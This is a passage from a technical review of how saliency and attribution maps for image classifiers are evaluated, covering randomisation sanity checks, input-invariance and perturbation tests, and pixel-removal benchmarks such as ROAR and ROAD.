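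XRAI also gave the most similar maps for two separately trained networks of the same design, with a structural similarity of 0.643 for collapsed lungs and 0.836 for pneumonia. Part of this agreement may come from the shared segment borders, as with the grouped gradient maps in the previous section. XRAI failed a test in which Arun and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones. The next section covers this type of test.

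In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) compared seven methods on 500 skin photographs, using a ResNet-18 that distinguished melanoma from other lesions. Each method's score was its intersection over union with the lesion's outline, integrated over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, so the highest possible score was 0.9. XRAI scored 0.184, LIME 0.141, Grad-CAM 0.115 and Integrated Gradients 0.061. At a single threshold of 0.7, however, LIME scored slightly higher than XRAI (0.157 against 0.148). On small lesions, XRAI only narrowly outscored Blur Integrated Gradients (0.106 against 0.096). The Grad-CAM maps came from the third of the network's four main blocks rather than the last, which may have affected their score.

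XRAI did much worse on the bird photographs that Boubekki and colleagues used in 2024, although they ran the original authors' code. The table shows their combined localisation score.

| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 70.6 | 57.1 | 57.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 32.0 | 36.7 | 38.9 |
| XRAI | 54.4 | 31.3 | 29.8 |

XRAI scored far below Grad-CAM++ on every network, and on the two ResNets it scored below Integrated Gradients, the method it builds on. Boubekki and colleagues criticise Felzenszwalb's segments for following edges that may not matter to the classifier. This can't fully explain the ResNet results, because XRAI used the same segments on VGG-16 and beat Integrated Gradients there by 22 points. Averaging the XRAI maps over segments derived from the network's activations raised the scores by 5 to 9 points.

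XRAI maps resemble those of the two approaches it combines. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) compared maps for a ResNet50 that detects AI-generated pictures and found XRAI similar both to the gradient methods and to a group that includes Grad-CAM and LIME. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of chest X-rays, found that XRAI and Grad-CAM generally marked similar regions, though these sometimes differed in size and intensity.

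Readers can also misread a bright region. *Predicting and Explaining Mobile UI Tappability with Vision Modeling and Saliency Analysis* (2022) used XRAI to explain a network that predicts whether people will see an element on a phone screen as tappable. Text beside a button may be bright because removing it would change the prediction for the button, even if the text isn't tappable. The study found that users needed practice to read the maps, and it warns against comparing XRAI values between pictures.

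## Tests that randomise the model or shift the input

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned, but stay the same after a change that doesn't affect the network's outputs. Researchers have turned both requirements into tests that don't need a human-drawn outline of the object.

### Replacing learned weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests. The better known one replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output:

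1. Compute the map of a picture with the trained network.
2. Give the layer that produces the logits random weights and compute the map again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, keeping the layers above it random, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

This took 17 rounds on Inception v3, an ImageNet network. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact, and got similar results.

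*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* measures the similarity between two maps in four ways: rank correlation between the pixels' signed attributions, rank correlation between their absolute values, structural similarity, and a comparison of edge directions in each part of the maps. An appendix tests these measures on unrelated maps by comparing real maps with random noise. All the average scores were within 0.005 of zero.

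The table also includes the second test, which trains a network on shuffled labels.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Map changes substantially | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |
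| Guided Backpropagation | Map hardly changes | Map changes, but still marks most of the object |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by Guided Backpropagation, also hardly changed when the weights were random. Mucsányi and colleagues add that the SmoothGrad map came to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than pure noise.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM passes their tests and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. On Inception v3, however, the structural similarity scores of all three methods stayed similarly high. Grad-CAM maps are coarse and smooth, which may raise their score whatever the weights are.

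The failure of Guided Backpropagation is easiest to see in an X-ray from a contest on estimating children's bone age. Adebayo and colleagues computed one map with a trained Inception v4 and another with a completely random one. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist who found the first sensible would have found the second just as sensible. This fits the proof, described earlier, that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a random network.

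### Why multiplying by the picture misleads the eye

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between the signed maps and the originals fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the maps still resembled the originals when signs were ignored.

Simple arithmetic can produce this split. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, of which 80 are zero and 20 are equally bright. Multiply it separately by two unrelated sets of random gradients that are negative as often as positive. Both products are zero at the same 80 pixels, so the rank correlation of their absolute values is about 0.98. With the signs kept, it is about zero.

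Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ImageNet pictures and found that the picture dominated the product even when the random gradients changed drastically. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that multiplying by the input carries the picture's structure into the map, whatever the model's weights are. They caution that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text.

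A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows the same effect. Its gradient is $w$, so random weights give a map of pure noise. Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so it gives a noisy copy of the picture. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of one half, which would violate completeness.)

### Training on shuffled labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled all the training labels and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training pictures. Such a network has to memorise the labels and does no better than chance on new pictures. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing.

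They use CT scans to explain the purpose of shuffling the labels. If a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps, the maps could not have explained how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. In their results, an analyst judging by eye could have mistaken some Integrated Gradients maps from the shuffled-label network for legitimate explanations.

This test is weak on digits because a network that memorises shuffled labels must still tell the images apart, and only the strokes vary much between them. A map that marks the digit may therefore be faithful to both this network and the one trained on the true labels.

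### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared several saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data, and found a striking resemblance, especially for Guided Backpropagation and its variants. Edges often lie on the object that a viewer expects to matter, so the viewer can mistake an edge detector's output for an explanation. To reveal anything about the classifier, a saliency map must at least show something that an edge detector does not.

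They also showed how edges can get into the gradient map of an untrained network. Their example slides one random 3-by-3 filter over a grey picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The derivative for the pixel at row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1} \sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

where $w_{kl}$ are the filter's weights and $a$ is 1 if the ReLU at that position is active and 0 if it is not. In an evenly coloured area, the nine ReLUs around a pixel are all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some are active and others are not, so the derivative differs and the edge shows up.

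The gradient is correct in this example, because the random network is sensitive to edges. So a map that looks like the output of an edge detector can be correct, but a viewer can't tell from its appearance whether the network learned anything.

### The choice of task can decide the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that Adebayo and colleagues tested the methods on unsuitable tasks. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so if a random network also preserves the digit's shape, faithful maps of the trained and random networks will look alike and the method will seem to fail the test. ImageNet pictures, with their single centred object, may have the same problem.

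In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder, because it affects both the trained network and the pictures used for testing. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over several tasks. If $S(x; M)$ is the map of picture $x$ for network $M$, the effect of training is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

where $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is an untrained one. The test of Adebayo and colleagues corresponds to using only natural tasks.

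Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks in which the useful part of the picture is known:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the altered pictures. For intact digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- **Digits and shapes.** They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the object that the network needed.
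- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from a fixed group of five classes that included espresso but not baboon. After fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy, and both methods marked only the espresso.

These results contradict the claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. They are based on example maps rather than similarity scores, but the differences in the examples are large.

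But they don't show that the method can separate classes. The baboon was irrelevant to every class the fine-tuned network could output, so a map could leave it out without containing any information about the chosen class. The earlier finding that Guided Backpropagation maps hardly differ between classes therefore still stands.

Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, with suitable tasks, the test is too weak to separate the two methods. They still agree with the test's premise that a method is useless for finding errors in a network if its maps don't depend on that network.

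### What random top layers leave intact

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did poorly on the randomisation test, but they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients when Binder and colleagues replaced highly ranked patches of the picture with blurred ones. Several of the researchers had helped to develop LRP, so they had a stake in the answer, but readers can check their arguments independently.

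Their first objection concerns structural similarity. For two patches $A$ and $B$ with equal averages, it reduces to

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. With variances of 0.05 and $C = 0.001$, a covariance of 0.02 gives a similarity of 0.41, and a covariance of zero gives 0.01. Unrelated noise has zero covariance on average, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect score. Noisy gradient maps benefit from this too, and the score can't separate the effect of the random weights from the noise that was already there.

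The other objections concern the networks. While the lower layers keep their learned weights, a faithful map may have good reason to stay similar:

- **Ignored features stay ignored.** If the lower layers don't respond to a part of the picture, no layer above them can use it. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer, and areas such as grass and the surface of a lake stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps.
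- **Skip connections preserve the output.** In a ResNet, part of the signal bypasses the random layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of ResNet-34, its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, and its maps barely changed.
- **Strong activations tend to stay strong.** Random weights are unlikely to make weakly active units matter more than strongly active ones.

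Binder and colleagues support the last point with a theorem about a single unit that receives a strong group and a weak group of inputs. Each strong input is at least $K$ times as large as any weak one, and the weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the weak group's total matches or exceeds it is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( K \sqrt{\frac{n_{\text{strong}}}{n_{\text{weak}}}} \right)$$

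For groups of equal size and $K = 5$, that is about 6%. It rises to 25% with $K = 10$ and 100 weak inputs for every strong one. A large number of weak inputs can therefore sometimes outweigh a few strong ones.

These arguments explain why a map might change little in the first few rounds of the test. They are weaker when every layer is random, because no learned features remain. The bone-age maps came from a fully randomised network, so remaining features can't explain why they were indistinguishable.

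The patch test is also inconclusive, because maps with almost no information about the class can still score well on removal tests, as Zheng and colleagues argued.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether the random weights affect the map at all, not to rank methods that pass. They also stress that ignoring signs can change whether a method passes. Sundararajan and Taly had shown in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes if the maps keep their signs.

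### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One, Smooth MPRT, averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing maps, to reduce the effect of noise on the comparison. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, which destroys the learned features first.

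With this averaging, the gradient-based maps became much more similar to their randomised versions, while those from Guided Backpropagation and the $z^+$ rule of LRP barely changed. The largest gap in structural similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains part of the gradient's advantage in the original test, but most of the gap remained.

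Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that Smooth MPRT scores a cleaned version of the map, which may misrepresent the noisy one that users see.

Efficient MPRT needs only two maps, one from the trained network and one from a fully random network. It sorts each map's attributions into bins by value and calculates the entropy of the bins, which is highest when every bin contains the same share of pixels. The score is the relative rise in entropy:

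$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}, \qquad \xi(e) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

Here $e$ is the original map, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random network and $p_b$ is the share of pixels in bin $b$. If 70% of the original attributions fall in one of four bins and 10% in each of the others, the entropy is 0.94. An even spread after randomisation has an entropy of 1.39, so the score is 0.47.

The entropy doesn't depend on where the attributions are. If the random network's map had the same values at completely different pixels, the score would be zero. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to the weights.

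Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on two ImageNet networks and two smaller datasets. No method was consistently best, and Guided Backpropagation now ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad. A map of random numbers scored lower than in the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still narrowly beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or the epsilon rule of LRP.

They also measured how reliable the tests were. A reliable test should give stable results after slight disturbances and different results after severe ones, and a perfect score is 1. Each revised test scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but all the scores were between 0.52 and 0.74, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

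The maps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat with the weights, so Hedström and colleagues say they all pass the yes-or-no version of the test. This seems to conflict with Adebayo and colleagues' verdict on Guided Backpropagation, but a measurable change can be too small to see on the map. The yes-or-no version also needs a threshold before it can reject any method, because hardly any are completely unaffected by the weights.

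Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because noise drawn anew each time would also pass. A failure is most informative when the whole network has been randomised and the picture contains something that the trained network should ignore. If the maps still look the same in that case, people can't use them to tell a trained network from an untrained one on that task.

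### Adding a constant to every image

The opposite kind of test makes a change that should not matter. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, add the same constant $m$ to every image and adjust the first layer's bias to cancel it. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, so

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

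Every later layer receives the same values as before, so the output for each picture is unchanged. Kindermans and colleagues call a method input invariant if its map also stays the same.

Suppose a linear unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1. Its input image has two pixels with values 0.8 and 0.3, where black is 0 and white is 1. Subtracting 1 from both pixels moves black to −1 and white to 0, and the bias becomes 1.1 to keep the output unchanged.

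| | Original scale | Shifted scale |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 0.8, 0.3 | −0.2, −0.7 |
| Output | 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4 | −0.4 + 0.7 + 1.1 = 1.4 |
| Gradient | 2, −1 | 2, −1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6, −0.3 | −0.4, 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.6, −0.3 | −0.4, 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 1.6, −0.3 | 1.6, −0.3 |

The shift reverses the signs of gradient times input and makes the second pixel the more important one, although the unit computes the same output from the same picture.

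Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLUs, which classified MNIST digits with 98.3% accuracy on both scales. The gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline each gave the same map on both scales. Gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did not. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method it averaged.

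PatternAttribution, which Kindermans helped develop, also passed. It takes its reference point from how the inputs vary with the output, and adding a constant doesn't change that variation.

When the constant was a checkered pattern instead of a single number, Integrated Gradients failed even with a black baseline. This baseline was a uniform image at the lowest pixel value, but a black image on the shifted scale is not uniform because it also contains the pattern. If the baseline is shifted along with the images, the difference between image and baseline stays the same, and Integrated Gradients passes for any constant.

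The test thus reveals an ambiguity in the baseline more than an error in Integrated Gradients. A zero baseline means black on the original scale and white on the shifted one, so the two maps compare the photograph with different images. Users can avoid the problem by choosing an actual picture as the baseline and preprocessing it in the same way as the photograph.

A method that passes this test isn't necessarily invariant to other harmless changes. If someone doubles all the values in the red channel and halves the first layer's weights for red, the model's outputs stay the same. Gradient times input also stays the same, but the gradient for red is halved, so the gradient map can change. Nielsen and colleagues list input invariance among the general requirements for attribution methods, but each method has to be checked against each kind of change.

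### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani and colleagues reported in 2017 that tiny alterations to a picture can change its saliency map while the prediction stays the same. Nielsen and colleagues want the map to stay stable in this case, but to change clearly if a tiny alteration changes the prediction. A method whose maps stayed the same under all small alterations would fail the second requirement.

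The usual explanation is curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. An extreme example is a function that returns the larger of two pixel values, as a max-pooling layer does. For the values 0.501 and 0.500, the gradient is 1 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. Swapping the values makes the gradient 0 for the first pixel and 1 for the second, although each pixel changes by only 0.001 and the output stays at 0.501.

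| Map of the two pixels | Values 0.501 and 0.500 | Values 0.500 and 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.501, 0 | 0, 0.501 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1, very many copies | 0.503, 0.497 | 0.497, 0.503 |
| Gradient of a smoothed maximum | 0.502, 0.498 | 0.498, 0.502 |
| Gradient averaged over a superpixel containing both | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

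Integrated Gradients doesn't help here, because the larger pixel is larger along the whole path from the baseline. SmoothGrad helps because its noise makes each pixel the larger one about half the time.

The smoothed maximum in the table is $\frac{1}{10} \ln(e^{10x_1} + e^{10x_2})$. It removes the sharp corner, but it can exceed the true maximum by up to 0.07. Kokhlikyan and colleagues similarly replaced ReLU and max-pooling with smooth functions in real networks. The explanations did better on infidelity, a measure that compares a map's attributions with the changes in output when the input changes.

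Besides their limit for the plain gradient, Bhusal and colleagues derived one for Integrated Gradients in the same one-layer network, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. If the picture changes from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ and the baseline $x'$ stays fixed, the map changes by at most

$$\left( \sup |H'| \, \lVert w \rVert + \tfrac{1}{2} \sup |H''| \, \lVert w \rVert^2 \, \lVert x - x' \rVert \right) \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert$$

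The first term accounts for the change in the pixels' distances from the baseline. The second accounts for the change in the gradients along the path, and it grows with the curvature $H''$. The factor of one half is there because the change in the picture grows gradually from zero at the baseline to its full size at the photograph.

The limit for the plain gradient lacks the first term and the distance to the baseline, but this doesn't make it more stable than Integrated Gradients, because multiplying by this distance also makes the whole map larger. Neither limit covers ReLUs or max-pooling.

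People can also alter maps deliberately. Kindermans and colleagues made an unrelated drawing appear in several methods' maps of a digit without changing the prediction. They say a viewer would notice this in a picture but might miss similar tampering in a model for sound or text.

### Whether smoothing or grouping helps

Smoothing makes a map less sensitive to small changes in the image, but it can hide differences between networks. In tests by Hedström and colleagues, averaging over noisy copies of the image made gradient maps from trained and random networks look more alike. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) treats such smoothing as a trade-off between stability and fidelity.

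Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with smoothing inside the network, and the smoothing also made maps steadier under noise. They report no loss of faithfulness on a removal test, but stability under noise doesn't show how the maps would change if the model's weights were randomised.

Grouping pixels into superpixels has a similar effect in the two-pixel example, but only because both pixels are in the same superpixel. If a border ran between them, the attributions would still switch places completely. The superpixels also depend on the image, so a slight change to it may move the borders. Gong and colleagues' stability theorem doesn't cover changes to the image, because it compares two networks on the same image with the same superpixels.

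Grouping pixels doesn't remove the effect of a constant shift either. In the linear unit, the average of gradient times input over the two pixels is 0.65 on the original scale and 0.15 on the shifted one.

Superpixels can count against a method in the randomisation test because their borders stay the same when the model's weights are randomised, which makes the maps look more alike. This may partly explain why XRAI failed the test on chest X-rays. Comparing only each segment's signed average attribution would remove the effect of the shared borders.

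## Tests of faithfulness by pixel removal and by planted features

A map that changes with the network's weights can still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers test whether a map marks the right pixels by removing pixels and measuring the effect, or by building a task where they already know which pixels can matter.

### What else changes when pixels disappear

Removing pixels can lower the class probability because the pixels held evidence, or because the network has never seen pictures with holes in them. Deletion and insertion scores assume the first cause. To measure how large the second can be, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour (*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on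 pictures with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged pictures therefore still held most of the information, and most of the first network's errors came from the pictures' unfamiliar look.

A map can therefore get a good deletion score by giving the highest ranks to the pixels whose removal does the most damage, even if the network did not use them for its original prediction. The fill for removed pixels can also favour some maps over others, as it may have done in the tests on industrial defects.

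Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, point out that a removed patch can still influence the output through its shape and location. For example, if a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, blacking them out leaves a black silhouette of the bird. The network may still classify the image as a bird, which gives the accurate map a poor deletion score.

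### ROAR, which retrains the network

Hooker and colleagues designed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain) to separate lost information from unfamiliar pictures:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

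Lower accuracy indicates a better map, because it means the removed pixels held information that the new networks could not find elsewhere. Each entry in the table is the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, averaged over five networks. Birdsnap contains photographs of birds, and Food 101 contains photographs of dishes.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
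| Random pixels | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients | 69.8% | 64.5% | 82.9% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with gradients | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad with gradients | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse here than a random ranking of pixels. Hooker and colleagues report this for every removal level, but their figures contain small exceptions. With 10% of pixels removed, Guided Backpropagation narrowly beat the random ranking on all three datasets.

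Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random pixel selection by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy copy's map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the maps instead of their mean. Both also worked well with Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation in place of the plain gradient.

The other methods did poorly partly because the test ranked pixels from the most positive value to the most negative. A pixel with a strongly negative derivative therefore stayed in the picture until the end, though it can matter as much as a strongly positive one. When Hooker and colleagues squared the maps before ranking, which has the same effect as ignoring the signs, all three basic methods did slightly better than random. Signs may also explain why accuracy on Birdsnap fell by only two points with SmoothGrad. The last 10% of the pixels were those with the most negative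 averages, and if many of them lay together on the bird, they could have been enough to identify it. The table is therefore much stronger evidence against signed rankings of these maps than against the same maps displayed without signs.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. It hardly separated the methods.

### Retraining changes the question

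A deletion test measures how much one particular network needs the removed pixels, while ROAR measures what any network of the same design could learn from the pixels that remain. The results differ when the data contain the same information twice.

For the classifier that calls every animal in snow a wolf, a faithful map marks the snow. Once the snow is removed from the training pictures, a new network can learn to recognise wolves by their muzzles and ears. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful map a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one being explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy when a larger share of the pixels is removed.

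Hooker and colleagues validated ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. When they removed features using a ranking that put the 12 uninformative ones first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone. They conclude that ROAR correctly identifies this ranking as the worst possible one.

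But the formula they used to generate the data suggests another reading, because all 16 features shared a source of noise. A smaller version has three features, where $z$ determines the label and $\eta$ is the noise:

$$x_1 = 0.1z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = 0.2z + \eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

If each feature also has a little noise of its own, the best linear model is nearly $5(x_2 - x_3)$, which equals $z$. It relies heavily on $x_3$ to cancel the shared noise, although $x_3$ contains no information about the label. Setting $x_3$ to zero leaves $z + 5\eta$, and the model fails. A retrained model can use $10(x_2 - x_1)$ instead and performs almost as well. The drop without retraining therefore came from the model's use of $x_3$, not from strange inputs, and ROAR cannot detect that use.

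*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) proves the general point with an even simpler case. Each image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and its label equals the first pixel. Some networks' maps rank the first pixel highest, and other networks' maps rank the second pixel highest. If every map is replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel highest, the new map contains no information about any network. It still gets the best possible ROAR score, because a network retrained without the first pixel can only guess.

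### ROAD, a cheaper variant

ROAR also needs a great deal of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained 2,700 networks, five on each of 540 altered datasets. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels, with three training runs each. This already required 120 runs, so the paper used CIFAR-10 instead of ImageNet.

ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which Rong and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the original network, which is the one the map is meant to explain. It fills each removed pixel with a slightly noisy weighted average of its neighbours, so that the gap looks less strange and its outline is harder to see. However, a single missing pixel in a snowfield gets almost exactly its old colour back, while the middle of a large gap cannot be recovered from the surroundings. Maps that mark scattered pixels would therefore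 tend to do worse than maps that mark connected areas, even if both were equally faithful.

### Whether the scores reward connected regions

Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing pixels without using any information about the network. One erased random individual pixels, and the other erased one random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species.

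| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores far better on ROAR at every level of removal. A network can learn to fill in scattered gaps, but a large rectangle usually hides most of the bird.

This makes random pixel removal a weak baseline for any map with connected regions. Hooker and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the picture. Their controls did not include a random rectangle, so the shape of the removed areas may explain part of the two methods' large lead. The same bias may have helped the superpixel method SWAG in its retraining test.

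Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps, or replaced each value with the largest value nearby. Both operations use only the map, so they cannot add information about the picture or the network. The researchers made 81 comparisons for each operation, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal levels.

| Test | Better after taking the local maximum | Better after blurring |
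|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

Many of the differences were small, and Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth, gave mixed results. The pattern fits an earlier experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), where Grad-CAM scored slightly better than the paper's own pixel-level method on CIFAR-10, and smoothing the pixel maps made the results similar.

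These results don't prove that blurred maps are less faithful. Blurring can't add information to a speckled map, but it may make it easier to see which area the network used, just as blurring a noisy photograph may make the subject easier to recognise. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it contains no information for blurring to reveal.

The 2024 study of Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS) found a similar problem with a different score. Boubekki and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on 1,000 pictures from STL-10. They removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured the area under the curve of the class's logit, as a percentage. A good map should give a large area. This test produces the same pictures as an insertion test with the same fill, in reverse order, so the score has the same weaknesses.

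| Map | Single pixels | Averaged over SLIC segments | Averaged over NAS segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 25.1 | 69.3 | 61.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 47.7 | 42.1 | 46.9 |

Averaging over SLIC segments almost tripled the score of relevance propagation. SLIC has no access to the network, so the gain can't come from better knowledge of what the network uses. On bird photographs, the same averaging had lowered this method's localisation score. Connected regions alone did not guarantee a better score, since averaging made Integrated Gradients worse, possibly because positive and negative values cancel within a segment.

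Boubekki and colleagues also searched greedily, without using a map, for the order of removing segments that kept the area as large as possible. This reached 87.8 with SLIC and 91.1 with NAS, at least 10 points above every map they tested. In one picture, the search hid a bird first, but the network still recognised the shape of the hole it left. In the two other pictures they show, the main object disappeared last, as one would expect. Hiding the bird first may be a valid way to keep the logit high, but few people would accept that the bird's pixels are the least important.

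### Grids with cells that cannot matter

A test does not need to remove pixels if its designer knows which pixels cannot have influenced the output. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), Rao, Böhle and Schiele built such a test from two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs. They chose photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and measured the share of a map's positive attribution that fell in the correct cell. A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1.

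In the ordinary version of this test, the network processes the whole grid, and a map for one class is supposed to mark only the photograph of that class. But if the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one breed can raise the logit of the other, so a map that marks both may be right.

Rao and colleagues therefore disconnected the cells. Each photograph passes through the convolutional layers alone and has its own final classifier, so no other cell can influence its logits. Any attribution outside the cell must then be wrong. They also put photographs of the same class in the top left and bottom right corners, to catch methods that mark every object of a class whether or not the network used it.

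With VGG11 and ResNet-18, the families of methods behaved differently:

- **Gradient methods** were almost perfect on the disconnected grids, because the derivatives for disconnected cells are exactly zero. On the ordinary grids, their maps at the input were so noisy that positive attribution was nearly as likely outside the correct cell as inside.
- **Grad-CAM** did well on the ordinary grids but marked both photographs of the repeated class on the disconnected ones. The cause is again its averaging of gradients over all positions, and LayerCAM, which skips this step, avoided the error.
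- **Covering patches** worked well on the disconnected grids, since covering a disconnected cell changes nothing. RISE, which covers many random areas at once, gave noisy results on both.

The near-perfect scores of the gradient methods are little evidence of their quality within a cell, because a map of random noise multiplied by the gradient would also leave disconnected cells blank. Rao and colleagues accept this limit and claim only to separate possible attributions from impossible ones.

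Rao and colleagues also question the usual comparison of Grad-CAM with pixel methods, because Grad-CAM explains only the few layers after the last convolutional one, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. When they applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at that last convolutional layer, both methods located the correct cell about as well as Grad-CAM. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in other tests may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than the formula.

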